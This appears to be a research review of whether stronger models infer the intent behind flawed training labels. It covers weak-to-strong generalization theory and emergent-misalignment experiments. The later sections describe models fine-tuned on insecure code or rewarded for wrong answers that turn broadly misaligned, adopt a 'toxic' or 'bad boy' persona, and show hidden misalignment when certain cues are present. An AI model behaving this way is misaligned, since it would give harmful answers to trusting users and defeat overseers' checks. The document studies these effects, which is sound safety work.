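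In the paper's main example, the desired concept is talking like a pirate. The labels come from Falcon-7B, a small model prompted to answer questions in that style. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it began with "Ahoy, me hearties!" and named John Wayne, but the correct answer is Paul Newman. A good student model should learn the pirate style from this label and ignore the claim about John Wayne.

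Within this framework, ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels can't separate the two. Somerstep and colleagues model it as a compromise between fitting the teacher's labels and staying close to the pretrained model, with a number η for how strongly training holds the student back. They prove a lower bound on the student's error:

error ≥ (1/(1+η))² × teacher's error + (η/(1+η))² × pretrained student's error + a term that is never negative

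When η is zero, the student inherits all of the teacher's error. When η is very large, the student hardly changes, so its facts stay accurate but it never learns to talk like a pirate. At η = 1, the bound includes a quarter of each model's error, so the student may beat its teacher. But no value of η removes the error, and more labels don't help. The teacher has the right concept but bad facts. The pretrained student has the opposite problem, so a compromise between their answers includes some of both errors.

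Somerstep and colleagues instead have the student, the strong model, identify the concept first. They put several weakly labeled examples in its prompt, ask it to answer each training question afresh, and then fine-tune it on the new answers. In the theory, the student reweights each concept by how well it predicts the examples, as in Bayes' rule, and then answers with its own version of the concept that has the most weight. Given such examples, GPT-3.5 replied in pirate style that Paul Newman played Billy the Kid. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the influence of wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, though more slowly when the teacher is worse.

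They tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the student, and GPT-4o scored its replies from 1 to 10 for content and for style. With Mistral-7B as the teacher, the new method scored 7.07 for content and 7.85 for style on one set of questions. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model scored about the same for style (7.87) but much lower for content (3.12). They couldn't apply the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues because they had no access to GPT-4o-mini's parameters. Instead, they imitated it by training on the teacher's answer and the student's own answer side by side. This scored 7.18 for content but only 3.57 for style, and raising η would have a similar effect.

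One reason this framework gives only limited support to the argument about intent is that its proof assumes the teacher's errors never resemble a rival concept. This assumption fits the misprinted key but excludes the altered one. If the errors did resemble a rival concept, such as "an author who misleads patients", the same reweighting would increase that concept's weight. The mathematics of inferring an aim could therefore also produce a bad persona, which is roughly what would have to be true for the two inferences to be of the same kind, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

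The second is that the student infers the concept from examples in its prompt, not during ordinary fine-tuning. According to the framework, fine-tuning falls short because it averages answers without choosing among concepts. Premise 2, however, is about students that were fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge other theories, based on different assumptions, in which ordinary training on weak labels provably helps, but those theories don't rely on the student identifying a concept.

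Marks and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, describing fine-tuning as a Bayesian update in which each training example raises the weight of the personas that would have produced it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this the "inference account". On this account, competently bad data is evidence about who produced it, so the model revises its picture of the author and uses that picture everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is more cautious, and puts "infer" in quotation marks when suggesting that models pick up high-level properties of the process behind their training data. These accounts could all be partly right, since fine-tuning might select among personas while averaging over facts. If so, fine-tuning would be a better mechanism for premise 3 than for premise 2.

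In a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) allow for a student that doesn't know how its teacher's labels are biased. They think it's unreasonable to expect a pretrained model to know this exactly. Without that knowledge, even the method that relabels the data leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the student keeps giving some weight to the wrong concepts.

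Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does reach the correct answer. It finds the separate concepts in the strong model's data and in the weak labels, matches each weak concept to its nearest strong counterpart, and answers with the strong version. The matching works only if the teacher's distortions are small enough that each weak concept stays closer to its own strong counterpart than to any other. In a small test with two personas, the procedure taught the desired persona with no loss of accuracy. They say it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

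### Would a strong enough student become a mimic?

The forum post that compared weak labels to a textbook full of typos raises the question of whether a student with unlimited labels would really end up copying its teacher. One might expect it to if it can represent every hypothesis the teacher can.

The post gives a coin-flip example to show why this doesn't follow immediately. The teacher believes a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. If we ask it for one flip at a time, it produces a mixed sequence such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. A student with only those two hypotheses can't explain this sequence, because any mixed sequence rules out both. It would need a third hypothesis, a fair coin, which the teacher never had. To imitate the teacher, the student has to represent the teacher's uncertainty as well as its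 hypotheses, and that takes a much stronger model. The post compares this to emulating an old video game console, which only a far more powerful computer can do faithfully.

One reader objected that the teacher thinks only all heads or all tails is possible, so it's unfair to expect the student to have a hypothesis for mixed sequences. The example does depend on drawing each flip separately. But weak supervisors also label each item separately, so their uncertainty can show up as inconsistency in much the same way.

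The same example suggests that the protection is temporary. A strong enough student will have the fair-coin hypothesis, or its equivalent for a real teacher, and the post's author expects it to end up mimicking the teacher, at least with enough training data. On this account, the gain from weak labels comes from the student's inability to model its teacher's mistakes, so it eventually disappears as students get stronger.

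This is a serious problem for premise 2. A student model that has inferred both the task and the labeler's habits can predict both the correct answer and the label the labeler would write. Ordinary training on weak labels rewards it only for matching the label, so a student with a perfect model of the labeler could reproduce all of the labeler's mistakes. Inferring intent improves accuracy only if something else, such as limited training or a confidence loss, leads the student to output its own best estimate of the correct answer.

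Burns and colleagues raise the same concern using the term "human simulator", which comes from earlier theoretical work and means a model that learns to output what a human would say instead of its own best prediction. They warn that their experiments may understate the danger. Their students had little reason to learn in pretraining what mistakes small models make, whereas future models trained on human labels will have seen an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes. According to the forum post, mimicry would also become easier if the student's pretraining data included the weak model's own output.

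As a remedy, the post proposes treating each weak label as partial evidence. The student might double the odds that a label is correct, so that odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 and a probability of 67% becomes 80%. This alone would only delay mimicry, because enough labels would still add up to near certainty. The post therefore also proposes limiting the weak model's total influence, with each further label counting for less.

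## What explains the gain from weak labels?

The best evidence for premise 2 is that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often each student agreed with its supervisor on test examples. Agreement fell as the students grew, on language tasks, chess and reward modeling, especially on examples the supervisor had got wrong. The larger students behaved as if they could tell which labels were mistakes, which is surprising because training rewarded every student for matching the labels, mistakes included, and a larger model has more capacity to match them.

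On yes-or-no questions, though, this drop in agreement is largely the accuracy gain described in another way. When the supervisor is wrong, a student that disagrees with it must be right. Any student that does better on the questions its supervisor misses will agree less with its errors, whether it inferred something about the supervisor or just knew the answers. Chess is a better test because most positions offer many bad moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and pick a different bad one. Agreement fell with student size in chess too, even though accuracy hardly rose with size when the supervisor was very small, so some of the larger students' disagreement probably didn't correct the supervisor's errors.

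Students also commonly copied their supervisors' mistakes. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on every task and at every size. A student that always answered correctly would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on exactly 70% of questions, so higher agreement means the student repeated some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the cases where it worked best, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's labels.

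Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They cite earlier research on distillation, which found that models are surprisingly bad at reproducing each other's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so. On this explanation, the errors were harder to learn than the task, so the larger students didn't need to judge any label to be wrong.

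### Changing which labels are wrong

If the gain depends on how hard the mistakes are to learn, it should change when different labels are wrong, even if the number of wrong labels stays the same. Burns and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The simplest test used linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and cannot reason about a labeler. The features came from the internal activations of a GPT-4-family model as it processed science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. It nearly did, and so gained little accuracy. A second version replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. A third version added random errors to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The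 student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the extra errors, because it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They also made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. In one set, the wrong labels were placed at random. In the others, they were placed on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently right. The students' results varied widely between these sets. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved for a while and then began to learn its mistakes. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the mistakes much faster. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

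The result for long questions counts against premise 2. No sensible labeler would deliberately give the opposite answer whenever a question is long, so a student looking for a plausible intention should have easily dismissed these errors. An ideal reasoner might eventually accept such an odd rule after enough examples, but the students learned it faster than they learned a real model's mistakes. This suggests that how quickly they learned a pattern depended on its simplicity rather than on how likely anyone was to have intended it.

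In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak label trivial to copy. They added a line to every prompt that gave the label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. Average PGR with ordinary fine-tuning was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. If anything, the added line should have helped a student that infers intentions, because it separated the labeler's opinion from the truth more clearly than an ordinary label does. Instead, the students used it as an easy way to predict the label.

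However, making the weak labels harder to copy is not enough to produce a gain. When the researchers added random noise to real weak labels, students copied the supervisor's labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This fits the result with linear classifiers, where students removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's systematic errors.

### Learning the mistakes during training

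Students can also lose part of their gain as training continues. In reward modeling, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. When the gap was narrow, accuracy usually kept rising.

To measure the loss, Burns and colleagues checked each student against the correct answers during training and picked the point where it scored highest. This can't be done in practice, because weak supervision is meant for cases where the correct answers aren't available. On reward modeling, stopping at that point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On language tasks, it raised PGR by about 15 points compared with the end of training, and by about 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels.

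Accuracy falls within a single epoch, before the student has seen any example twice. The student can't be recalling individual labels, so it must have learned something general about what the supervisor gets wrong. In the medical textbook example, it has started to predict the answer key. This doesn't rule out that the student can infer the intent behind the labels, since ordinary training rewards copying them whether or not it does. But to the extent that these students learned anything about their labeler, it made them less accurate.

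The confidence loss seems to work partly by preventing this overfitting. On language tasks with a wide gap between the weak and strong models, stopping training at the best point, rather than at the point chosen using held-out weak labels, raised PGR by about 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### Knowledge that the labels bring out

Two further experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that much of the gain comes from information already in the student model. In one, they used correct labels to train linear classifiers on strong models' internal activations, to test how easily the right answer could be read from them. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. The average rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier on correct ones. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct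 labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels therefore made the right answer easier to read from the activations, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own output.

In the other experiment, on the reward-modeling task, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred. Weak supervision came afterward. The extra stage raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 30% to 40%. Since the added stage used no labels, it couldn't have taught the student anything about the weak supervisor's intentions or habits. The student may have learned something about good replies, though, because some of the text could have come from people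 or stronger models.

Both results are what we would expect if the student uses a concept it already has. They are also compatible with the student inferring the labeler's intent, since it would need the right concept before it could infer that the labeler was using it. The experiments don't show that the student makes this further inference.

### Mistakes that a student cannot fit

Theorists have proved that a student can outperform its teacher in several simplified settings, and none of the proofs requires the student to represent its labels as coming from a teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a student that can't fit its teacher's mistakes without making other errors. Its argument has four steps.

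1. Give each example a neighborhood of similar examples, such as paraphrases of the same review.
2. Assume that the student is *robust*, meaning that it usually gives neighbors the same answer.
3. Assume that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, a condition they call *expansion*.
4. A student that copies a wrong label will then tend to give the same wrong answer to the neighbors, and so disagree with their correct labels.

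Suppose a hostile review is wrongly labeled "positive", while nine paraphrases of it are correctly labeled "negative". A student that gives all ten the same answer can match nine labels by answering "negative" but only one by answering "positive", so training to match the labels pushes it toward the right answer. Without assumptions like these, the student's true error is guaranteed only to be no higher than its rate of disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error rate. Lang and colleagues prove a much tighter limit when there is enough expansion, meaning that wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors. This limit allows the student to be more accurate than its labels.

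They use a very crude teacher to show why the student matters. It labels a review "positive" if it contains the word "incredible", "negative" if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, copy the rule perfectly, and learn nothing else. A simple classifier built on Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences, improves on the rule and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word. Both students get the same labels, and therefore the same evidence about the labeler, but they differ in which reviews they treat as similar.

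This could give larger models an advantage that doesn't depend on understanding labelers. A small model might represent a sarcastic review much like sincere praise, so the wrong label "positive" would match the labels on similar reviews. If a larger model groups the review with other complaints instead, the wrong label would conflict with most of theirs.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the size of the gain to the *misfit*, which is how far the student remains from its teacher's labels after training. For tasks where the answer is a number and error means average squared error, they prove that

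student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The reason is geometric. If the truth is among the patterns the student can represent, the teacher's error splits into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. An error of 0.30 might split into 0.18 and 0.12. The student fits the labels as closely as it can, so it copies the first part, which becomes its own error, and leaves out the second, which is the misfit. This is Pythagoras' theorem, with squared errors in place of the squared sides of a triangle. For a linear student, the two sides of the formula are equal. The proof covers any student whose possible answers form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also possible.

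The student may be unable to represent the truth exactly, and it is trained on a limited number of labels. Charikar and colleagues account for both limits by adding a remainder to the right-hand side. One part of the remainder shrinks as the student's representation gets closer to the truth. The part that depends on the number of labels is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

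The formula applies only to a student that matches the labels as closely as it can. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since a student that answered at random would often disagree with its teacher without being more accurate. The formula also explains why the students did so badly when the label was in the prompt. A student that can match every label has no misfit, so the formula guarantees no gain.

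Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the structure of the supervisors' errors can strongly affect the student's error in the same kind of setting. They construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest errors fall among the patterns the student can represent.

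They also prove that weak labels alone cannot always reveal whether a student is correcting its teacher. In one of their examples, the inputs and the weak labels are identical under two versions of the truth. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 under one version and raises it by 1 under the other. No amount of unlabeled data or study of the supervisors' answers can distinguish the two versions, but a few correct labels can. A student that tried to infer the labeler's aim here would face the same limit, so it would need some prior knowledge of the truth, which a pretrained model may have.

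### Early stopping, averaging and the size of the student

Several recent proofs use random-feature models, which are simple neural networks with a fixed, random first layer. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the model has no pretraining or concepts about people. Its size is its number of neurons.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a small teacher of this type and a student with an unlimited number of neurons. The student learns the broadest patterns in its labels first and finer detail later. Much of the teacher's error is in the finer detail, so if training stops at the right time, the student's error can be roughly the square of the teacher's. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error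 of around 0.01, ignoring constant factors. No stopping time can do better than the square. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher and the gain disappears.

The new analysis builds on work by Medvedev and colleagues, who proved the same limit by a different method, and also covers tasks that mix simple and complex patterns. The gain can be smaller on these tasks because the student has to train for a long time to learn the complex patterns, and by then it has learned too many of the mistakes in the weak labels.

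The same rise and fall can occur when a network learns its own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses data with easy and hard clues to the right answer. For example, a dog's face may be easier to learn to recognize than its tail. The weak network can learn only the easy clues, and it guesses on examples that have only hard ones. But it correctly labels the many examples that contain both, and the student can learn the hard clue from those labels. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy while its answers still differ from a noticeable share of its labels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the student fitted every label, its error returned to about the teacher's level.

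Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that a student can beat its teacher even when both have the same capacity and training rule and the student is trained to completion, provided the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large.

Even a student that can copy its teacher exactly may not do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies such a student, which fits every training label from a teacher that is barely better than guessing. Given enough labels, the student still becomes almost perfectly accurate on new examples, because its features emphasize the true pattern more than the teacher's do. The weak correct signal adds up across the labels, while the student fits the errors using a very large number of minor features that hardly affect its other answers. With too few labels, the student does no better than guessing.

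These results conflict on what happens as students grow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a reason why larger students would do better. A teacher retrained on different samples would make somewhat different mistakes each time. They prove that a student beats its teacher when its answers are close enough to a particular average over the possible teachers, which they call the posterior mean. In an example based on ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, making the student large enough guarantees this. The student is only fitting weights, not reasoning about its teacher, although the term "posterior mean" may suggest otherwise. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the possible teachers share.

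Under the geometric argument, however, a larger student may inherit more of its teacher's errors because it can represent more of them. Charikar and colleagues therefore treat "strong" as having a good representation of the task, which isn't always the same as being large. In one of their experiments with little data, the less expressive model had the better representation, so it was the strong model in this sense.

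Regularization, such as the penalty in ridge regression, can matter as much as size. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast errors fall as data grows. When the teacher's error comes mostly from sensitivity to its particular training sample, and its settings are not optimal, the error of a student with the right size and penalty can always fall faster than the teacher's. In some cases the student reaches the best possible rate even though the teacher's error never approaches zero. But the student can't improve on the teacher's rate if the teacher's settings are optimal, so its advantage in this setting comes from making up for poor choices in the teacher's training.

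All these students can surpass their teachers without representing a labeler, so a gain from weak labels is not by itself evidence that a student has inferred anyone's intent. Any case for premise 2 therefore needs evidence beyond the gain. The proofs don't rule out that large language models infer intent, because a pretrained model, unlike the random-feature models, has learned a great deal about people and their mistakes.

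### Flipped labels in a prompt

A model can learn a task from a few labeled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In the theory of Somerstep and colleagues, a student identifies the labeler's concept this way, so prompts are a promising place to look for this inference. Burns and colleagues tried prompting with five weakly labeled examples on seven language tasks. Small students did poorly, but the largest did at least as well as they had after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still.

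The largest models could already do many of these tasks from a written instruction alone, so they may not have needed to learn much from the flawed examples. This result therefore may not show that larger models are better at working out a task from such examples.

Reversing the labels removes this problem, because a model that relies on what it already knows will then disagree with the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 examples of each answer and flipped a growing share of the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the models against the original labels. A model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score close to 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

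When every label was reversed, large models often gave the reversed answers, while small models hardly changed theirs. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Google's PaLM models give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size, and they showed the same trend, with accuracy as low as 31%. Larger models also did much better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to work out from the examples what each word stood for.

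These experiments are the best evidence here that larger models are better at inferring what a set of labels is for, but they show this only in a limited sense. A complete reversal is a simple, consistent rule, so a model can follow it by detecting the pattern, without inferring why anyone would label reviews that way.

The behavior is also nearly the opposite of what premise 2 describes. Larger students are supposed to disregard the wrong answers in weak labels, but here the larger models adopted them. Both could be true if larger models followed consistent rules and ignored scattered errors, but a later test makes this less likely. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) treated flipped labels as noise and found that increasing their share hurt larger models more, while smaller ones stayed about the same. It also found that larger models paid attention to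 both relevant and irrelevant sentences in a prompt, whereas smaller ones focused on the relevant ones. So larger models seem to be more responsive to whatever the prompt contains, including its errors.

Whether a model follows the labels depends on its training as well as its size. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. The tuned models' accuracy on the correct labels never fell below chance, as it would have if they had followed the reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols for labels can undo this effect. Models of every size became much better at following reversed labels, even though the training included none. Without making a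 model larger, developers can therefore change how much it relies on the examples rather than its own concepts.

A more recent test of small language models, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), reports that they never learn a reversed mapping. On two collections of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of their answers matched the reversed labels, which is about what guessing would produce. The paper emphasizes an "override rate" of zero, but the rate would be zero however the models answered. It counts answers that match both the correct label and the reversed one, which is impossible when every label is reversed. The figures near 50% are still consistent with the 2023 finding that small models can't fully adopt a reversed rule.

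### How much of premise 2 is left

The fine-tuning evidence supports the claim that students often learn the intended task because pretraining has made it easier to learn than their supervisor's mistakes. Greater size can help by giving the student better concepts. This claim is weaker than Premise 2, which holds that larger students recover more because they infer what the labels were meant to convey. The weaker claim explains why random errors do little harm, why simple patterns of error do a lot, and why the gain almost vanishes when the label is in the prompt. Inferring intent is compatible with most of these results but isn't needed to explain any of them, and it has trouble accounting for how quickly students learned to reverse their answers to long questions.

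The two accounts differ on what should happen when a student is good at predicting its labeler. If gains depend on the labeler's mistakes being hard to learn, they should shrink as models get better at predicting what their labelers will say. If students can separate a labeler's intent from its labels, then knowing the labeler better should help them, at least when training gives them a reason to report their own best answer.

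A direct test would change only what the student is told about the source of its labels, as the preface does in the textbook example. Researchers could tell one student that its labels came from a model that misreads sarcasm, tell another that the same labels came from a model that misreads long reviews, and see whether the two discount different labels. None of the experiments above made this comparison, so the stronger version of premise 2 remains possible but has little direct support. The prompting results support it most directly, but larger models were also more easily misled in that setting.

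## How flawed data can be read as a sign of bad intent

No experiment has tested premise 2 by changing only the apparent source of the labels. Researchers have come closer to such a test for premise 3. They trained models on the same harmful outputs in different contexts, some of which made the outputs look malicious and others innocent, and then compared the models on unrelated questions.

### The insecure-code experiment

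Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also lets everyone on the computer change the copy. The replies contained only code. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers also deleted comments, checked variable names and filtered out explicit mentions of security, so a reader could notice the problem only by understanding the code.

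The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

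The 20% figure depends heavily on which questions are asked. Betley and colleagues selected these eight questions, and the rate was much lower on a further set they had fixed in advance. They told the referees that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect.

They compared the insecure-code model with three others.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the model learns to reply | Similar broad misalignment? |
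|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Code with an undisclosed security hole | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Requested insecure code | Code with a security hole, for example for teaching | The same insecure code | No |
| Jailbreak data | Something harmful | What the user asked for | No |

Another dataset consisted of lists of numbers, with no code or harmful advice. To make it, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed that instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the lists, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The new model also became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Lists that GPT-4o produced with a benign instruction, or with none, had almost no effect.

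### The same code with a different request

The model trained on insecure code that users had asked for is the most important comparison for premise 3. The two versions of the dataset contain the same code and differ only in the users' messages. If the code itself were harmful to train on, perhaps because such code tends to appear near hostile text on the internet, both versions should have done the same damage. Betley and colleagues made this point to a referee who suspected that sinister vocabulary in the code had caused the damage.

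The apparent reason for the security hole changes with the request. The Assistant is doing what the user wants when it answers the teaching request, but with an ordinary request it puts a hole in the program of someone who trusts it. This result led Betley and colleagues to their hypothesis about perceived intent and prompted a referee to describe fine-tuning as "inferring" motivations.

The request changes the motive, but it also makes insecure code the correct answer. GPT-4o could presumably write a vulnerable program for a teacher before any fine-tuning, so it may have had less to learn from the training examples. This would reduce the side effects of training even if the model did not represent anyone's reasons. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a context in which the bad behavior is expected but not innocent.

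### Telling the model to be evil

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) created such a context with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the flawed data as usual, and removed the sentence before testing the model.

Adding a sentence throughout training that called the Assistant evil almost completely prevented broad misalignment from insecure code. It also worked for a dataset in which the Assistant cheats on small tasks, and for a third dataset described below. The models still wrote insecure code without the added sentence, so they had learned this narrow habit. The same sentence greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

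Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence works by "explaining away" the malicious intent that the model would otherwise infer from the data. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence if the sprinkler is on. Similarly, an instruction to be evil accounts for the bad code, so the code is no longer a reason to think that the Assistant is malicious by default.

However, the technique also works on traits that involve no bad motive to explain away, such as writing in Spanish. In another experiment, the training data consisted of correct answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

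Tan and colleagues therefore also offer a more general explanation, which is that training changes a model more when the model assigns the target output a low probability. If the prompt already makes Spanish or insecure code likely, training does less to change how the model behaves without the prompt. They tested this by first teaching a model that a character called Alice speaks German. After that, the prompt "You are Alice" inoculated the model against learning to speak German in general. Without the first stage, the same prompt had no effect.

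The wording of the prompts also gives some evidence about motive. One prompt that worked against insecure code told the model that its code often contains a subtle error, but that outside of code it is "a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not work. Another effective prompt describes an evil assistant, rather than a good one with an odd flaw. The two effective prompts imply very different motives, but both lead the model to expect bad code.

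This favors the surprise explanation. If the model had been working out *why* the code was insecure, we might expect malice and an innocent flaw to have different effects. A defender of premise 3 could reply that both prompts have the same effect because each explains the code without requiring a change in the Assistant's normal character. This is reasonable, but it reduces premise 3 to the claim that a model generalizes less from behavior that the context already explains.

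A smaller experiment suggests that the meaning of the prompt may not always matter. Training GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving copy of itself raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favorite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about *hating* owls prevented this, as did one about loving them, but one about loving birds did not. But Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked somewhat better against the effects of insecure code than prompts mentioning only being evil. Surprise could explain that difference too, if malice describes the data better.

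### Misalignment that returns with a prompt

The innocent request for insecure code did not keep the model fully aligned. When Tan and colleagues tested models trained on data containing this request under the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. They gave no such answers under the default prompt, and the original model gave none under either prompt. The trained models also wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the version without the innocent request.

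This makes the control harder to interpret. If the request had convinced the model that the Assistant was a helpful teacher's aide, reminding it of the classroom should have made it behave well. Instead, the reminder brought out some of the misalignment that the request was supposed to prevent. The model seems to have learned something bad from the code and associated it with the classroom setting. The model may never have fully believed the stated purpose, since people sometimes invent good reasons for wanting dangerous code. If so, the control doesn't show what happens when a model infers an innocent motive.

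Inoculated models have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues could bring back the models' misalignment fairly easily with other system prompts, including one that only mentioned the security of the code the model writes. They were surprised that this prompt worked, because it had not appeared in training and did not ask for anything harmful outside programming.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar results for three remedies: inoculation, mixing the bad data with good data, and fine-tuning the model afterward on helpful, honest and harmless replies. After any of these, a model can look aligned on standard questions but still show the same broad misalignment as an untreated model when a certain cue is present. The inoculation experiments showed that these cues can be hard to predict.

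An innocent or explanatory context therefore appears to limit where a model misbehaves more than it changes what the model learns. This is still evidence that context matters a great deal, but a model could learn to behave badly in similar situations without inferring why whoever wrote the data behaved badly.

### A persona that the model already has

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the best-known account of what changes inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

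1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processes pretraining text, which produced 2.1 million features.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on flawed data and find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on the test questions.
3. Strengthen each of these features artificially in the original model to see whether its answers become misaligned, and weaken them in the misaligned models to see whether the answers improve.
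4. Interpret the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the datasets in that comparison.

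Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens a bad character because doing so makes those answers more likely. The model then expresses the character's opinions about power, crime and other people, as well as giving bad advice.

This explanation is compatible with inference of motive, because it describes a way fine-tuning could carry out that inference. It also fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, since the same feature represents the character and produces the behavior.

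Even so, the steering experiments show only that the feature affects the answers, and it may not have grown stronger because the model drew a conclusion about an author. A more direct test would train the model on the same insecure code with and without an innocent request, then compare the feature's strength. If the feature tracks the apparent motive, it should rise much less when the training request is innocent, even when the test prompt mentions a cybersecurity class.

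The other features also make malice a less certain explanation. Several represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice, and one represents humorous descriptions of what *not* to do. Someone who gives terrible advice as a joke has a different motive from someone who wants to hurt people. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had more in a feature for understatement. The models may have picked up different characters from different data, as a reader might, or they may have just picked up the tone.

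Wang and colleagues also obtained the effect without any flawed examples. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. When the grader rewarded incorrect answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having another persona, such as a "bad boy". The model had no dataset author whose motive it could infer. The persona explanation still applies, since rewarding bad answers strengthens whatever character tends to give them. Premise 3 covers this case only if the "author" is the Assistant itself.

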